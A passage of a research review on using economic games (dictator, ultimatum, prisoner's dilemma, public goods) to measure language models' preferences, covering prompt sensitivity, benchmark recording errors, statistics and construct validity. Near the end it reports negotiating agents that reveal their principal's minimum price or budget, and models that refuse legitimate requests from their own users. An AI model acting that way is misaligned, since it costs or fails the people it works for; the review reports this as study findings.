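The model Phelps and Russell tested is now dated, but their design is still useful. They also varied details that should not matter, including capital letters, the partner's pronoun, and the names and order of the options. For each of 15 role descriptions, they drew 30 random combinations of these details, and they treated each of the resulting 450 prompts as one participant. They then estimated how much cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma varied between prompts in the same persona group. If the average prompt in a group leads to 50% cooperation, a prompt one standard deviation above it leads to about 73%, and one that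 far below it to about 27%. That gap is wider than the one between the altruistic and competitive groups. Not all of it comes from trivial details, because the prompts in a group also used three different role descriptions and only some asked for an explanation.

Models can adopt an assigned trait but act on it less strongly than researchers expect. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) assigned greedy, fair or selfless personas to six models in an ultimatum game with up to five rounds of offers. Greedy proposers chose a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 opening offers, but they ended up with only 60% to 64% of the money on average, while the researchers had expected at least 70%. The researchers suspect that training for cooperation limits the models' greed. However, they chose the 70% threshold themselves,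 guided by earlier literature, and a lower one would have eliminated the shortfall.

#### Dark-personality prompts

*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 17 open models with up to 20 billion parameters. The prompts assigned one of five levels of the *dark factor of personality*, a psychological measure of how readily someone pursues their own interests at other people's expense. In an ultimatum game over €40, proposers chose between an equal split and keeping €32, and responders accepted or rejected an offer of €8.

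The models' fair offers fell from 91% at the lowest level of dark personality to 17% at the highest. Among people who had filled in a questionnaire on the same trait, fair offers fell from 90% to 34%. The steeper fall in the models is unsurprising, because a questionnaire only measures how dark a person's personality is, while the level-five prompt told the model to pursue its interests ruthlessly.

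Responders behaved differently, with their acceptance rate rising from 69% at level one to 92% at level three, then falling to 75% at level five. The explanations that models gave across the two roles changed steadily, and the share containing the word "fairness" fell from 89% at level one to 9% at level five. A researcher who scored the explanations instead of the choices would have concluded that personality strongly affected responders, although its effect on their choices was weak and irregular.

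The wording of the trait also mattered. In five of the models, Ferraz and colleagues compared the original descriptions with stronger ones that spelled out what each level implied for the payoffs. Among responders, darker personas accepted less often under the original wording (the correlation between level and acceptance was −0.29) but more often under the stronger wording (+0.46). The stronger wording also moved every model's acceptance rates further from the human ones.

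Even the human pattern is uncertain. The paper's introduction describes people with darker personalities as more willing to accept the unfair offer, but its results show acceptance falling by 76 percentage points from the lowest level of dark personality to the highest. One of these must have the coding reversed, so the comparison between models and people as responders is best left aside until someone has checked the original data.

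### Errors after the model has answered

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) gives a rare detailed account of recording errors. The two researchers rechecked their own benchmark against the raw replies from 1,855 games between seven models and withdrew several of their earlier findings.

#### Blank replies recorded as choices

The benchmark limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Some reasoning models used up the limit before answering and returned a blank reply. The program filled in a fixed move without marking the reply as missing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that move was defection. These filled-in defections made up 1,498 of the 1,920 moves (78%) by Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The first version of the paper had described this model as skilled at timing its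 defections.

A default like this can hide a model's real behaviour. If a model cooperates in 90% of the moves it makes, but 78% of its replies are blank and count as defections, its recorded cooperation rate is 0.22 × 90%, or about 20%. Across all the models in the benchmark, recorded cooperation fell to 76% in later rounds, while cooperation among valid replies stayed at 89% or more throughout.

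Replacing unusable replies with a default move can also inflate a model's score. In an auction game, the program substituted the theoretically best bid, so Kimi K2, which gave no usable reply 89% of the time, looked like an expert bidder. This also distorted the results of the models that played against it, because most of its bids came from a fixed rule. In a bluffing game, easy wins over opponents that mostly played default moves raised the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points.

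#### A wrong target

In the bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The higher claim earns more points, but the other player can challenge it, and a player caught bluffing loses points. Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared the models with an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

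In the equilibrium calculated for the audit, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and all others are honest. The bluffing rate is therefore 2/3 among players with a 3 or less, and 2/6, or 1/3, among all players. The first version of the paper used a target of 0.34 for players with low numbers, derived from payoffs that the program did not use.

The two errors happened to reinforce each other. The program recorded a blank reply as a claim of 1, which can never be a bluff, so the blanks lowered the recorded bluffing rate to 0.34 in the last rounds. The drop made it look as if the models were learning to play the equilibrium. In the valid replies, the rate stayed between 0.48 and 0.64 and did not settle at either figure.

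#### Missing data recorded as zero

The audit also reversed a finding about wording. The researchers had described the bluffing game to two models as a story, in formal terms, and as a bare list of payoffs. The first version of the paper wrongly reported that bluffing vanished with the formal and bare descriptions. The analysis program was looking for a field that those records lacked, and it counted the missing data as a rate of zero.

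| Model | Story | Formal | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |

*Corrected bluffing rates for players with a 3 or less, from ten games per version.*

GPT-4o mini's rate therefore rose about eightfold, while Claude's barely changed. Testing only Claude would have made the measure look reliable. The cause of the rise is unclear, because the story was also the only version that used the word "bluff", and the other two showed the range of permitted claims more prominently.

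Similar mistakes occur elsewhere. In October 2026, Yadav and colleagues corrected an analysis that had compared strategies which some personas never used.

Leaving out unusable replies is better than inventing choices, but it can still bias the score. Suppose a model gives 60 usable answers out of 100 in a dictator game over $100, with an average gift of $40. The average over all 100 would be $24 if every missing answer were $0, and $64 if every one were $100. A researcher can narrow this range by raising the token limit and asking again. If only a few answers are missing, the range is narrow enough to ignore.

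### A thousand answers are not a thousand subjects

For each condition, Ferraz and colleagues generated what they call 1,000 independent agents, all using the same model, prompt and temperature. They report that the models as a group made fair offers 49.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 49.3%), based on 169,981 choices. But those choices came from 170 combinations of model, personality level and temperature, with about 1,000 answers each, and the rates for the 17 individual models ranged from 2% to 94%. The interval is precise for these combinations, but it gives almost no idea of how often another model would make fair offers, or how the rate would change if the same personality were described differently.

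All 1,000 answers to one prompt come from the probability distribution that the model produces for that exact text. Collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of that distribution, but doesn't show how the model answers when the text changes.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A researcher writes five equally good versions of a dictator game over $100 and collects 200 answers to each. The standard deviation of the answers is $10 for every version.

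| Version | Average gift | 95% interval from its 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | $48.60 to $51.40 |
| B | $45 | $43.60 to $46.40 |
| C | $40 | $38.60 to $41.40 |
| D | $30 | $28.60 to $31.40 |
| E | $25 | $23.60 to $26.40 |

*Five wordings of one game, given to one invented model.*

The overall average is $38. If the researcher treats the 1,000 answers as independent, the 95% interval runs from about $37 to $39, and the model looks clearly more generous than people, who give $28 on average. If the researcher instead uses the five prompt averages as the data, the standard deviation is $10.37 and the standard error is $10.37 / √5 = $4.64. With only five values, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction, from about $25 to $51, so the data are compatible with a model that gives $28. A researcher who had used only version A would have reported a very generous model,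 one who had used only version E would have reported a slightly stingy one, and either estimate would have looked very precise.

The general formula for the standard error of the average is

standard error = √( *B*² / *k* + *W*² / (*k* × *n*) )

Here *B* is the standard deviation between wordings, *W* is the standard deviation of answers within one wording, *k* is the number of wordings, and *n* is the number of answers per wording. Increasing *n* reduces only the second term.

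| Wordings | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| 5 | 200 | $4.48 |
| 10 | 100 | $3.18 |
| 100 | 10 | $1.05 |

*How to spend 1,000 answers if* B *and* W *are both $10.*

*Benevolent Dictators?* used ten wordings and collected ten answers to each. Under the same assumptions, that design would have a standard error of $3.32. Collecting 100 answers to each wording instead of ten would lower it only to $3.18. If wording made no difference, *B* would be zero and one wording would be enough, but a researcher can find that out only by trying several.

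Accounting for this grouping can overturn results. When Yadav and colleagues reanalysed their 2,700 games with a method that allows for similarities between runs, the effects of the assigned personas largely held up, but most of the effects of different reasoning instructions did not. Moves within a game also depend on each other, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun resampled whole games instead of single moves.

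Comparing two models is easier if both receive the same wordings. Suppose a second model gives exactly $5 less than the first on each of the five wordings. The two models' intervals overlap almost completely, even though the first is more generous every time. The researcher should therefore calculate the difference for each wording and then the uncertainty of those differences.

These intervals apply only to wordings similar to the ones tested. Five versions of a prompt that differ only by a comma will produce a narrow interval but little evidence of reliability. It helps to have several people write the versions independently, and to settle the list before seeing any answers.

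### What makes a score reproducible

To repeat a test, or to find out why a repeat gives a different result, another researcher needs the exact model version and the test dates, because one product name can cover several models. Phelps and Russell tested three dated versions of GPT-3.5. Altruistic personas in the latest version cooperated at least 75% of the time with any partner, whereas those in the two earlier versions cooperated less with uncooperative partners. Companies also withdraw models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o mini after Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected their data, so nobody can now repeat that part of the benchmark exactly.

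A study should print every prompt in full, including the system prompt and anything earlier in the conversation, and should say if the system prompt was empty. It should give the temperature, token limit and reasoning setting. It should also report the average score and the number of answers for each wording, so that readers can calculate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts.

To check the data handling, readers need the number of blank, cut-off, refused and miscalculated replies for each model, the rule the program applied to each kind, the program itself and the raw replies. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found their mistakes by comparing the recorded moves with what the models had written, and they have published the transcripts with the valid moves marked. If they had kept only the table of moves, Kimi K2's blank replies would still look like defections.

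## Whether game scores reveal lasting preferences

A researcher can test many wordings, handle the data correctly and still misread a score. Suppose a model gives away $50 of $100 every time it plays the dictator game. Its score measures altruism only if it reflects a tendency to give up payoff for others that also appears outside the game. Whether a score measures what its name refers to is called *construct validity*.

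A model may also give $50 for other reasons. It may recognise a famous experiment and repeat its usual result, give the answer people approve of, give freely because it has no use for money, or try to help the user. To distinguish each of these explanations from a preference, researchers need to change the game in a way that would alter the model's answer under one but not the other.

### Recognising the experiment

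Language models learn from text that describes the classic games and their results. Asking a model whether it can identify a game does little to show how this training affects its play. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* asked twelve open-weight models to name each experiment from its instructions, and their answers did not predict how they played.

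A better test changes the payoffs so that the remembered answer no longer earns the most points. The paper puts the usual human cut-off in the ultimatum game at about a third of the sum. In the altered version, a responder that rejects an offer gets 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A responder that maximizes points should reject offers of 33 and 37, while one that repeats the human pattern would accept them. Each model received nine offers between 10 and 50, twenty times each.

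Only one of the twelve models put its cut-off in the right place. This small model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs), rejected offers up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two models raised their cut-off but not far enough, two lowered it, and three never had a clear one. Qwen3-32B rejected 30 but accepted 33, which the paper interprets as a memorised human boundary.

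Mild altruism could produce the same boundary. If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, a responder that accepts 33 gives up 7 points and the proposer gains 67. If it accepts 30, it gives up 10 and the proposer gains 70. A responder that values each of the proposer's points at 0.12 of its own would accept the first offer (0.12 × 67 = 8.0, more than 7) and reject the second (0.12 × 70 = 8.4, less than 10). Raising the responder's payment for a rejection from 40 to 60 would separate the two explanations, because the mild altruist would then reject offers below about 55, while a model with a memorised cut-off would still accept 33.

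The same model, Qwen3-32B, gave a clearer sign of memory in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs altered so that cooperating always gave a higher payoff than defecting. It never defected in the first nine rounds, but it defected in 32% of last rounds. Last-round defection is a well-known result in the ordinary game, but here it lowered the defector's own payoff, so self-interest does not explain it. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and more capable models may follow altered payoffs better.

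### Giving the approved answer

The best evidence that models favour socially approved answers comes from questionnaires. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models personas with known personality profiles and then gave them personality tests. On ordinary rating scales, the answers shifted strongly towards socially preferred traits. The researchers then built a test that asked the models to choose between two equally desirable statements in each of 30 pairs. This greatly reduced the shift, and the answers still largely matched the assigned profiles.

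Indirect questions can have a similar effect. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, describes models that avoided reporting less approved values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but showed them when the prompt presented a concrete situation. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) relates such gaps to economists' distinction between *stated preferences*, which people report, and *revealed preferences*, which researchers infer from choices. A dictator game is supposed to reveal preferences, but when the money is imaginary, a model gives up no more by answering $50 than by saying that sharing is good.

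Researchers could apply the matching method to games by offering the model two respectable options. For example, it might choose between $63 for itself and $68 for the other player, or $50 for itself and $100 for the other player. The first option is more equal and the second more generous, so a model seeking approval has little reason to prefer either. If it keeps choosing the same kind of option across many such menus, it probably puts some weight on equality or on the total payout. This method would not show whether the model is selfish, because a selfish option would look worse than the others. To test for selfishness, researchers need to compare the model's choices in an obvious test of generosity with its choices in a task where the generous option is harder to spot.

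### Having no use for money

Because a model never receives any money, its gift may show only that giving is free.

Changing how the prompt describes the money has had limited effects so far. Wang and colleagues measured the consistency of models' choices with an index that equals 1 when the choices perfectly fit some stable utility function. Removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered GPT's score on choices about risk by only 0.004. Multiplying the amounts by 10, 100 and 1,000 had a larger effect on Qwen, whose score on choices about sharing was 0.991, 0.968 and 0.935 respectively. A model can score highly on this index without caring about money, since it can divide meaningless points with perfect consistency.

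Other researchers have looked for rewards a model might have a use for. An early example is *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (2022), which tested a GPT-3.5 model in a trust game with and without such incentives. One of the researchers played the human role with his own money, so that the stakes were real for the human too. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asks models to choose between a gamble and a sure number of tokens, here a made-up currency. It then adds an explanation of what the final number of tokens determines. In one version, the tokens determine how many extra processor cores the recipient gets for future tasks, and in another, how strongly the recipient's later responses are steered towards helpful behaviour. In a third, a human receives $10 per token.

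Processor cores are a better reward than dollars for testing lasting preferences, because more computing power helps with almost any later task. But unless the researchers actually deliver the cores, a change in the model's choices shows only that it is sensitive to consequences described in a prompt. To learn whether a model will still give when it actually loses something by giving, researchers have to design the game so that giving makes the model worse at something it is trying to do.

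### Helping the user

Developers train chatbots to help the person they are talking to, so a model's gift may depend on who owns the money and who receives it. This training would favour keeping the user's money for them and giving generously when the user is the recipient, although several models that Cook and colleagues tested offered the user no more than they offered an unnamed player. Researchers can test this by changing only the owner and the recipient. If a model's generosity extends to recipients in general, it should still give a stranger some of the user's money.

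Even a purely helpful model might not keep everything for the user, because users may want it to be fair. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) collected ratings of how appropriate people find different splits, including splits by models acting on someone's behalf. In the dictator game, the estimated rating was −0.75 for giving nothing, 0.78 for giving 5 and 0.37 for giving 7. A model trained to do what people find appropriate could therefore give away a moderate amount of someone else's money without putting any weight of its own on the recipient's payoff.

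### Fifteen tasks and three dilemmas

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, reports the most thorough test of whether simple choices predict behaviour in more complex games. The researchers first gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen elicitation tasks, each a one-off choice from a menu that isolates one preference. Ten were established tests, including a version of the SVO items, and five were new. Some were about sharing money and others about paying for environmental benefits, such as retiring European emission permits.

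The same models then played three two-player social dilemmas lasting one to five rounds. Each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the *public goods game*, they decided how much to contribute to a common pot.
- In the *collective-risk dilemma*, they risked losing part of what they had kept if their joint contribution fell below a threshold.
- In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, they decided how hard to exploit a shared stock, which could collapse if they took too much.

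Each partner was a program that followed a simple rule, such as always choosing the same number or copying the model's previous move, and the prompt stated the rule. Each game had 500 scenarios with different payoffs, lengths and partners. The models played 100 of these ten times each and the rest once.

#### Separating preferences from mistakes

A low contribution does not always mean that a player is selfish. The player may value the partner's payoff but fail to notice that a contribution now affects later rounds. The researchers therefore estimated preferences and decision errors together. Their utility function is

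utility = *M* × [(1 − *s*) × own payoff + *s* × other's payoff] − *g* × gap + *v* × environmental outcome

Here *M* is the weight on money, *s* is the share of that weight that goes to the other player, *g* is the weight on inequality, and *v* is the weight on the environment. *M*, *v* and the absolute value of *g* add up to 1. A negative *g* means the player likes inequality.

A second set of parameters describes how the player turns these values into moves. The player may look only one round ahead, care less about later rounds, tend to repeat its last move, choose imprecisely between options of similar value, or sometimes pick at random. The elicitation tasks have no later rounds, so the researchers needed only the parameters for imprecise and random choice.

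#### Equal weights in the tasks, selfish play in the games

In the control condition, the prompt gave the models no priorities. All three models weighted the two players' payoffs about equally in the elicitation tasks (*s* near 0.5), but *s* was close to zero in all three games. The weight on the environment also fell, from a high value in the tasks to nearly zero in the common-pool dilemma. The weight on inequality was near zero in both settings.

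This difference can determine whether a player contributes everything or nothing in a public goods game. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to that player and gives 0.9 to the partner, so the player loses 0.4 per token. With *s* = 0.5, contributing a token changes the money part of the utility function by 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, so the player contributes everything. With *s* = 0.05, the change is 0.05 × 0.9 − 0.95 × 0.4 = −0.34, so the player contributes nothing.

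The researchers also used the estimates from the tasks to predict choices in the last round of each game, when planning ahead no longer matters. In all nine combinations of model and game, the model earned more for itself than predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. Poor planning over several rounds therefore cannot fully explain the mismatch between the predictions and the models' choices.

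Approval may be one reason, because a menu that only trades one person's money for another's is an obvious test of generosity, while a dilemma with several goals and rounds looks more like a problem to solve. The partner also differed. In the games, it followed a rule stated in the prompt, so the model may have treated it as part of the mechanism and not as somebody to benefit. Wording may also have affected the results, since the researchers used only one description of each game. Running the elicitation tasks with the same rule-following partner as recipient would help to separate these explanations.

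#### Where the inequality aversion went

The near-zero weights on inequality seem to contradict other estimates. Most of the models that Cook and colleagues tested looked strongly inequality averse, and Corazzini and colleagues estimated that Gemma-7B has a strong aversion to being ahead. Both results come from dividing a fixed sum, which cannot separate altruism from inequality aversion.

The two formulas overlap more than they appear to. Take a chooser with *s* = 0.5 and *g* = 0, who values both players' payoffs equally and does not care about the gap. Leaving the weight *M* aside, a split of $70 and $30 is worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50. The Fehr-Schmidt formula with *a* = 0.5 gives the same value, 70 − 0.5 × 40 = 50, and it does so for every split that leaves the chooser ahead. In general,

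*a* = *s* + *g* / *M*

*b* = *g* / *M* − *s*

where *a* is the Fehr-Schmidt weight on being ahead and *b* the weight on being behind. The chooser in the example has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5. Someone who sees only how this chooser divides $100 while staying ahead would find as much inequality aversion as in a person who dislikes the gap itself.

The fifteen tasks can tell the two apart because they include options that put the chooser behind.

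A high *a* from a fixed sum is therefore compatible with the near-zero *g* in the elicitation tasks, but not with the games, where *s* and *g* were both close to zero, so *a* must be too. The studies tested different models, so they do not show that a single model would produce all of these results.

#### Personas and predictions across games

The researchers also gave the models 24 personas with different priorities, 23 of which had target weights. The models followed the broad instructions well. In the games, *s* averaged 0.05 for personas meant to care only about their own payoff and 0.93 for those meant to care only about their partner's. The correlation between target and estimated weights was between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games and 0.83 in the tasks.

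Smaller differences in the personas' intended priorities often disappeared in the games. Personas meant to place a weight of one third on money averaged 0.47, and those meant to place one half on it averaged 0.48. Priorities could also weaken in a particular game. A persona that was supposed to care only about the environment had a weight of 0.99 on it in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

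The researchers fitted their model to one game and used it unchanged to predict moves in another. As a benchmark, they used an ideal player that had the persona's intended preferences and almost always made the best move. The transferred model usually predicted the most likely move at least as well as the benchmark did, although it had no access to the persona's instructions. It did slightly worse when predicting Qwen's moves in the common-pool dilemma, and when using Muse's moves in that dilemma to predict the public goods game. Models fitted to the collective-risk dilemma best predicted moves in both of the other games.

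These results are good evidence that behaviour in one dilemma helps predict behaviour in another. But they average over personas, so much of this link may come from the model receiving the same instruction in both games. The main evidence that the models' default behaviour is consistent is that *s* was near zero in all three games. It would be useful to repeat the prediction test in the control condition and compare its accuracy with that of predictions based on other models' average choices.

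### Changing the features behind a gift

Behavioural tests do not show whether a model uses the same internal process in different games. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a process in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the dictator game, the model gave 46.4% with a neutral prompt, 49.1% with a prompt that described it as generous and 22.1% with one that described it as selfish.

They used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a model's internal activity down into many separate features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They compared the activity produced by the words "generous" and "selfish" and kept features that differed in the same direction across nine pairs of prompts. They then selected the 2,048 with the largest differences, about 0.02% of all features. Many of these promote recognisable words, such as "split" and "equal" or "zero" and "minimal".

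To test whether the features affect giving, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced the features' activity with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Most of the effect came from 328 features that were relatively more active on reasoning problems than on tasks about stereotypes, sentiment and common misconceptions. Replacing these features' activity lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing that of a similar number of features associated with the other tasks lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing that of a random set of other candidate features lowered it by 0.6 points.

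The researchers then combined the two classified groups of features into a *steering vector*, similar to the control vector of Cook and colleagues, and used it with a neutral prompt. Adding the vector moved dictator gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. It also raised or lowered giving, contributions and offers in other games. In the trust game, the average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with the vector added and fell to 2.8% with it subtracted.

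This is strong evidence that the games share some internal mechanism, but it may not represent altruism. Adding the vector also raised the lowest offer the model would accept as a responder in the ultimatum game, which fits a preference for equal splits but not altruism. The vector may therefore push the model towards fairness, or towards the middle of the range.

As a control, the researchers applied the vector to three short arithmetic puzzles and found almost no change in the answers, so the vector does not simply raise every number. But these puzzles have one correct answer, which may be harder to shift than a free choice. In all the games they tested, a larger number was the fairer or more generous answer. A game in which the model chooses how much to take from the other player would be a harder test, because the vector should then lower the number.

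The model's default generosity varies between games, even though the vector has a wide effect. It gave away nearly half its money as a dictator but invested only 16.4% in the trust game, where each dollar sent is worth more to the other player, who may return some of it. A shared mechanism can produce very different behaviour depending on how strongly each prompt activates it.

### Borrowing people's social values

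Saponara and colleagues asked whether the SVO angle helps to predict what a model does in a game with several steps. They used the *Centipede Game*, in which two players take turns either taking most of a growing sum or passing. The first player can take 30 points and leave 10 for the other. If the first player passes, the second can take 60 and leave 20, and so on up to 180 and 60 at the sixth step. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the end takes the money at the first step, although both players would earn more if they kept passing for several turns.

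The human data come from *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, passing at the last step left both players with nothing for 164 people and led to an equal split for 162 others. The possibility of a fair ending led people to go beyond self-interest, and those who did not follow the selfish strategy had more prosocial SVO angles.

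Most of the eight models played much the same way whichever ending the game had. GPT-5.1 always passed when the game could end in an equal split, while its successor GPT-5.4 always took the money from the third step on. The models' SVO angles, which were already unstable, did not explain these differences.

The angle worked much better as an instruction. The researchers gave each model one human participant's six SVO choices, with the resulting angle and label, and told it to act accordingly. They repeated this for 56 profiles and weighted the results by how common each profile was among the participants. On average, this reduced the gap between the models' and people's probabilities of taking the money by 25% in the game that could end with nothing and by 36% in the game with a fair ending. Models given more prosocial profiles generally passed more often, as prosocial people did.

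The remaining differences were often large. In the game that could end with nothing, six of the eight models matched people less closely than a player who tossed a coin at every step. GPT-5.4 Mini matched people best in the fair-ending game but answered fewer than 23% of the questions correctly on a test of the rules, so a close match to human behaviour does not guarantee that a model understood the game.

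Saponara and colleagues conclude that SVO can be useful for simulating people even if models have no stable social preferences. A model only has to predict how a person with a given profile would play.

### Dilemmas with a moral side

A model disposed to cooperate should cooperate more when defecting does more harm. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, with and without a moral context. In one context, two business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the others, competing companies could earn more by violating users' privacy or harming the environment. The prompts did not give the models a goal, and the opponent either always cooperated or always defected.

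| Model | Neutral version | Moral contexts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

*Average cooperation reported by Backmann and colleagues. For public goods games, the figure is the share of the endowment contributed.*

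All nine models cooperated more in the moral contexts, by 8 to 48 percentage points. GPT-4o's score in the neutral game would greatly underestimate how often it cooperates when the other option is to break a contract or pollute. The ranking of the models changed less, with the two DeepSeek models and Qwen at the bottom in both versions.

The increase could reflect concern for the people who would suffer, or a response to words that make one option sound wrong. Harm to outsiders does not explain the pattern well. For most models, cooperation was highest in the contract scenario, where cheating hurts only the partner, and lowest in the privacy scenario, where it hurts users. Backmann and colleagues suggest that models may cooperate more with a business partner than with a competitor, and the contract scenario also involves a promise. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could describe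 the same harm in neutral terms, or use moral language for a choice that harms nobody.

The models also cooperated less when a low payoff could end the simulation early, so they took account of at least some of the described consequences for themselves. Rewording the prompts changed cooperation by less than two percentage points on average in the two models and two set-ups that the researchers checked. One of those models, GPT-4o, cooperated 48 percentage points more when the moral context changed. Responding little to phrasing but strongly to what is at stake is closer to a disposition than cooperating at a fixed rate would be.

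### What would count as a disposition

A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Some people, for example, are generous to friends but not to rivals. A model can have a disposition without having feelings. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 played the Centipede Game very differently, so a disposition belongs to a particular version of a model.

If game scores reveal lasting preferences, they should first be stable when only the presentation changes. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 versions of each of seven tasks, with different stories but the same payoffs. Using some of the versions, they fitted a simple formula that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs, then tested it on a version they had left out. They used total variation, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how far its predictions were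 from those of a formula fitted directly to that version.

The average distance was only 0.05 for choices between lotteries, but it was 0.46 in the public goods game, 0.48 in the ultimatum game and 0.53 in both the dictator and trust games. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the distance by 13% on average across all tasks but increased it by 21% in the ultimatum game. The four main models were fairly small. Some of the variation may be reasonable, because a new story can change what one player seems to owe another. Even so, a formula that describes a model's generosity in one story predicts its generosity in another poorly.

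A disposition should also predict behaviour in tasks that researchers did not use to measure it. The prediction should be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as the average choice of other models or the choice that the instructions obviously call for. The elicitation tasks failed this test for Gemma, Muse and Qwen, which showed equal weights in the tasks but played selfishly in the dilemmas. Choices in one dilemma were better predictors of choices in another, at least when the models had personas.

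The hardest requirement is that the behaviour persists when it has real consequences. Researchers could test this without paying a model, by giving two software agents separate tasks and limited computing time, and letting one transfer some of its time to the other. If the first agent gives away time that it needs, its own task fails. Researchers could vary how much the transfer harms the giver's task and how much it helps the recipient's, without mentioning fairness or a game. An agent that transfers more when the help is greater and less when the harm is greater, across many kinds of work, would show the trade-off that an altruism score is supposed to measure.

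## Whether human behaviour is the right standard

Suppose a model consistently prefers to give away half of the money in dictator games, where people give 28% on average. Whether that difference is a fault depends on what the model is for. Researchers who use a model to simulate people need its choices to match the spread of human choices. Researchers who use it to predict what people will do need accurate forecasts, whatever the model itself would choose. Anyone who wants a model to act well needs a rule about what it should do, and average human behaviour is only one candidate.

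| Aim | Standard | Verdict on a model that gives half |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating people | The human distribution of choices | Failure |
| Predicting people | Accuracy about what people do | None until someone asks it for a prediction |
| Acting well | A norm | Success if the norm is an equal split |

### One gift, three verdicts

Suppose a charity wants to know how 1,000 people would each divide $100 and asks the model 1,000 times instead. The model gives away $50,000 in total, while people would give about $28,000, and many would give nothing. The model has failed as a stand-in for people, although it might still predict their average gift correctly if asked.

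A simulation can also match human behaviour at first and then drift away from it. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* tested whether models' average contributions in public goods games came within 10 percentage points of the human figure. Eight of eleven models passed in the first round, when people contribute about half, but none passed in the tenth, when people contribute about 15%. Seven of the eleven contributed more at the end than at the start. Contributions from a simple program that contributes when others do fell from 48% to 7%, which is much closer to the human pattern.

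Those rising contributions can count in a model's favour if the standard is acting well rather than resembling people. Each of the four players had 20 points per round and received 0.4 points for every point in the pot. At the human level of 15%, each player ends the last round with 17 + 0.4 × 12 = 21.8 points. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 32. Gemma 2's contributions rose from 50% to 99%, which makes it a poor simulation of people, but a group that behaved this way would earn more than a typical human group.

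### Generosity with a user's money

In the usual dictator prompt, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used, the model keeps whatever it doesn't give, so no user loses anything when it is generous. But an AI agent that shops or negotiates for somebody is spending that person's money.

In law, an agent acts for a *principal*, here the user, and owes the principal loyalty. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), part of this duty is that all benefits of the agent's actions go to the principal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for people, uses a weaker definition, under which a loyal agent never accepts terms worse than the user's limit.

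The two definitions can conflict over the same deal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a used-car sale in which the seller tells the agent to ask for $15,000 and accept no less than $12,000. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $14,000. An agent that sells for $12,000 respects the seller's limit but leaves the buyer $2,000 that the seller might have had. A price of $13,000 divides the gain equally, as a fair proposer would in an ultimatum game, but still costs the seller up to $1,000.

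In a sample conversation, the agent reveals the seller's minimum and then accepts $11,500 from a buyer who threatens to leave. Li and Shi tested 13 models on such problems. Nine failed in fewer than 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mainly by refusing legitimate requests from their own users. A high failure rate on this test therefore doesn't show that a model is too generous.

An agent can also cost its user money without making a generous choice. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a rental negotiation in which GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. A landlord who knows the budget has less reason to accept a lower rent.

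*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* shows how much a person can lose when a cooperative agent acts for them. In its experiment, ChatGPT made choices on behalf of real participants, who could receive what it earned. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 5 units if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 8 and the other player got 1. ChatGPT always cooperated, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024).

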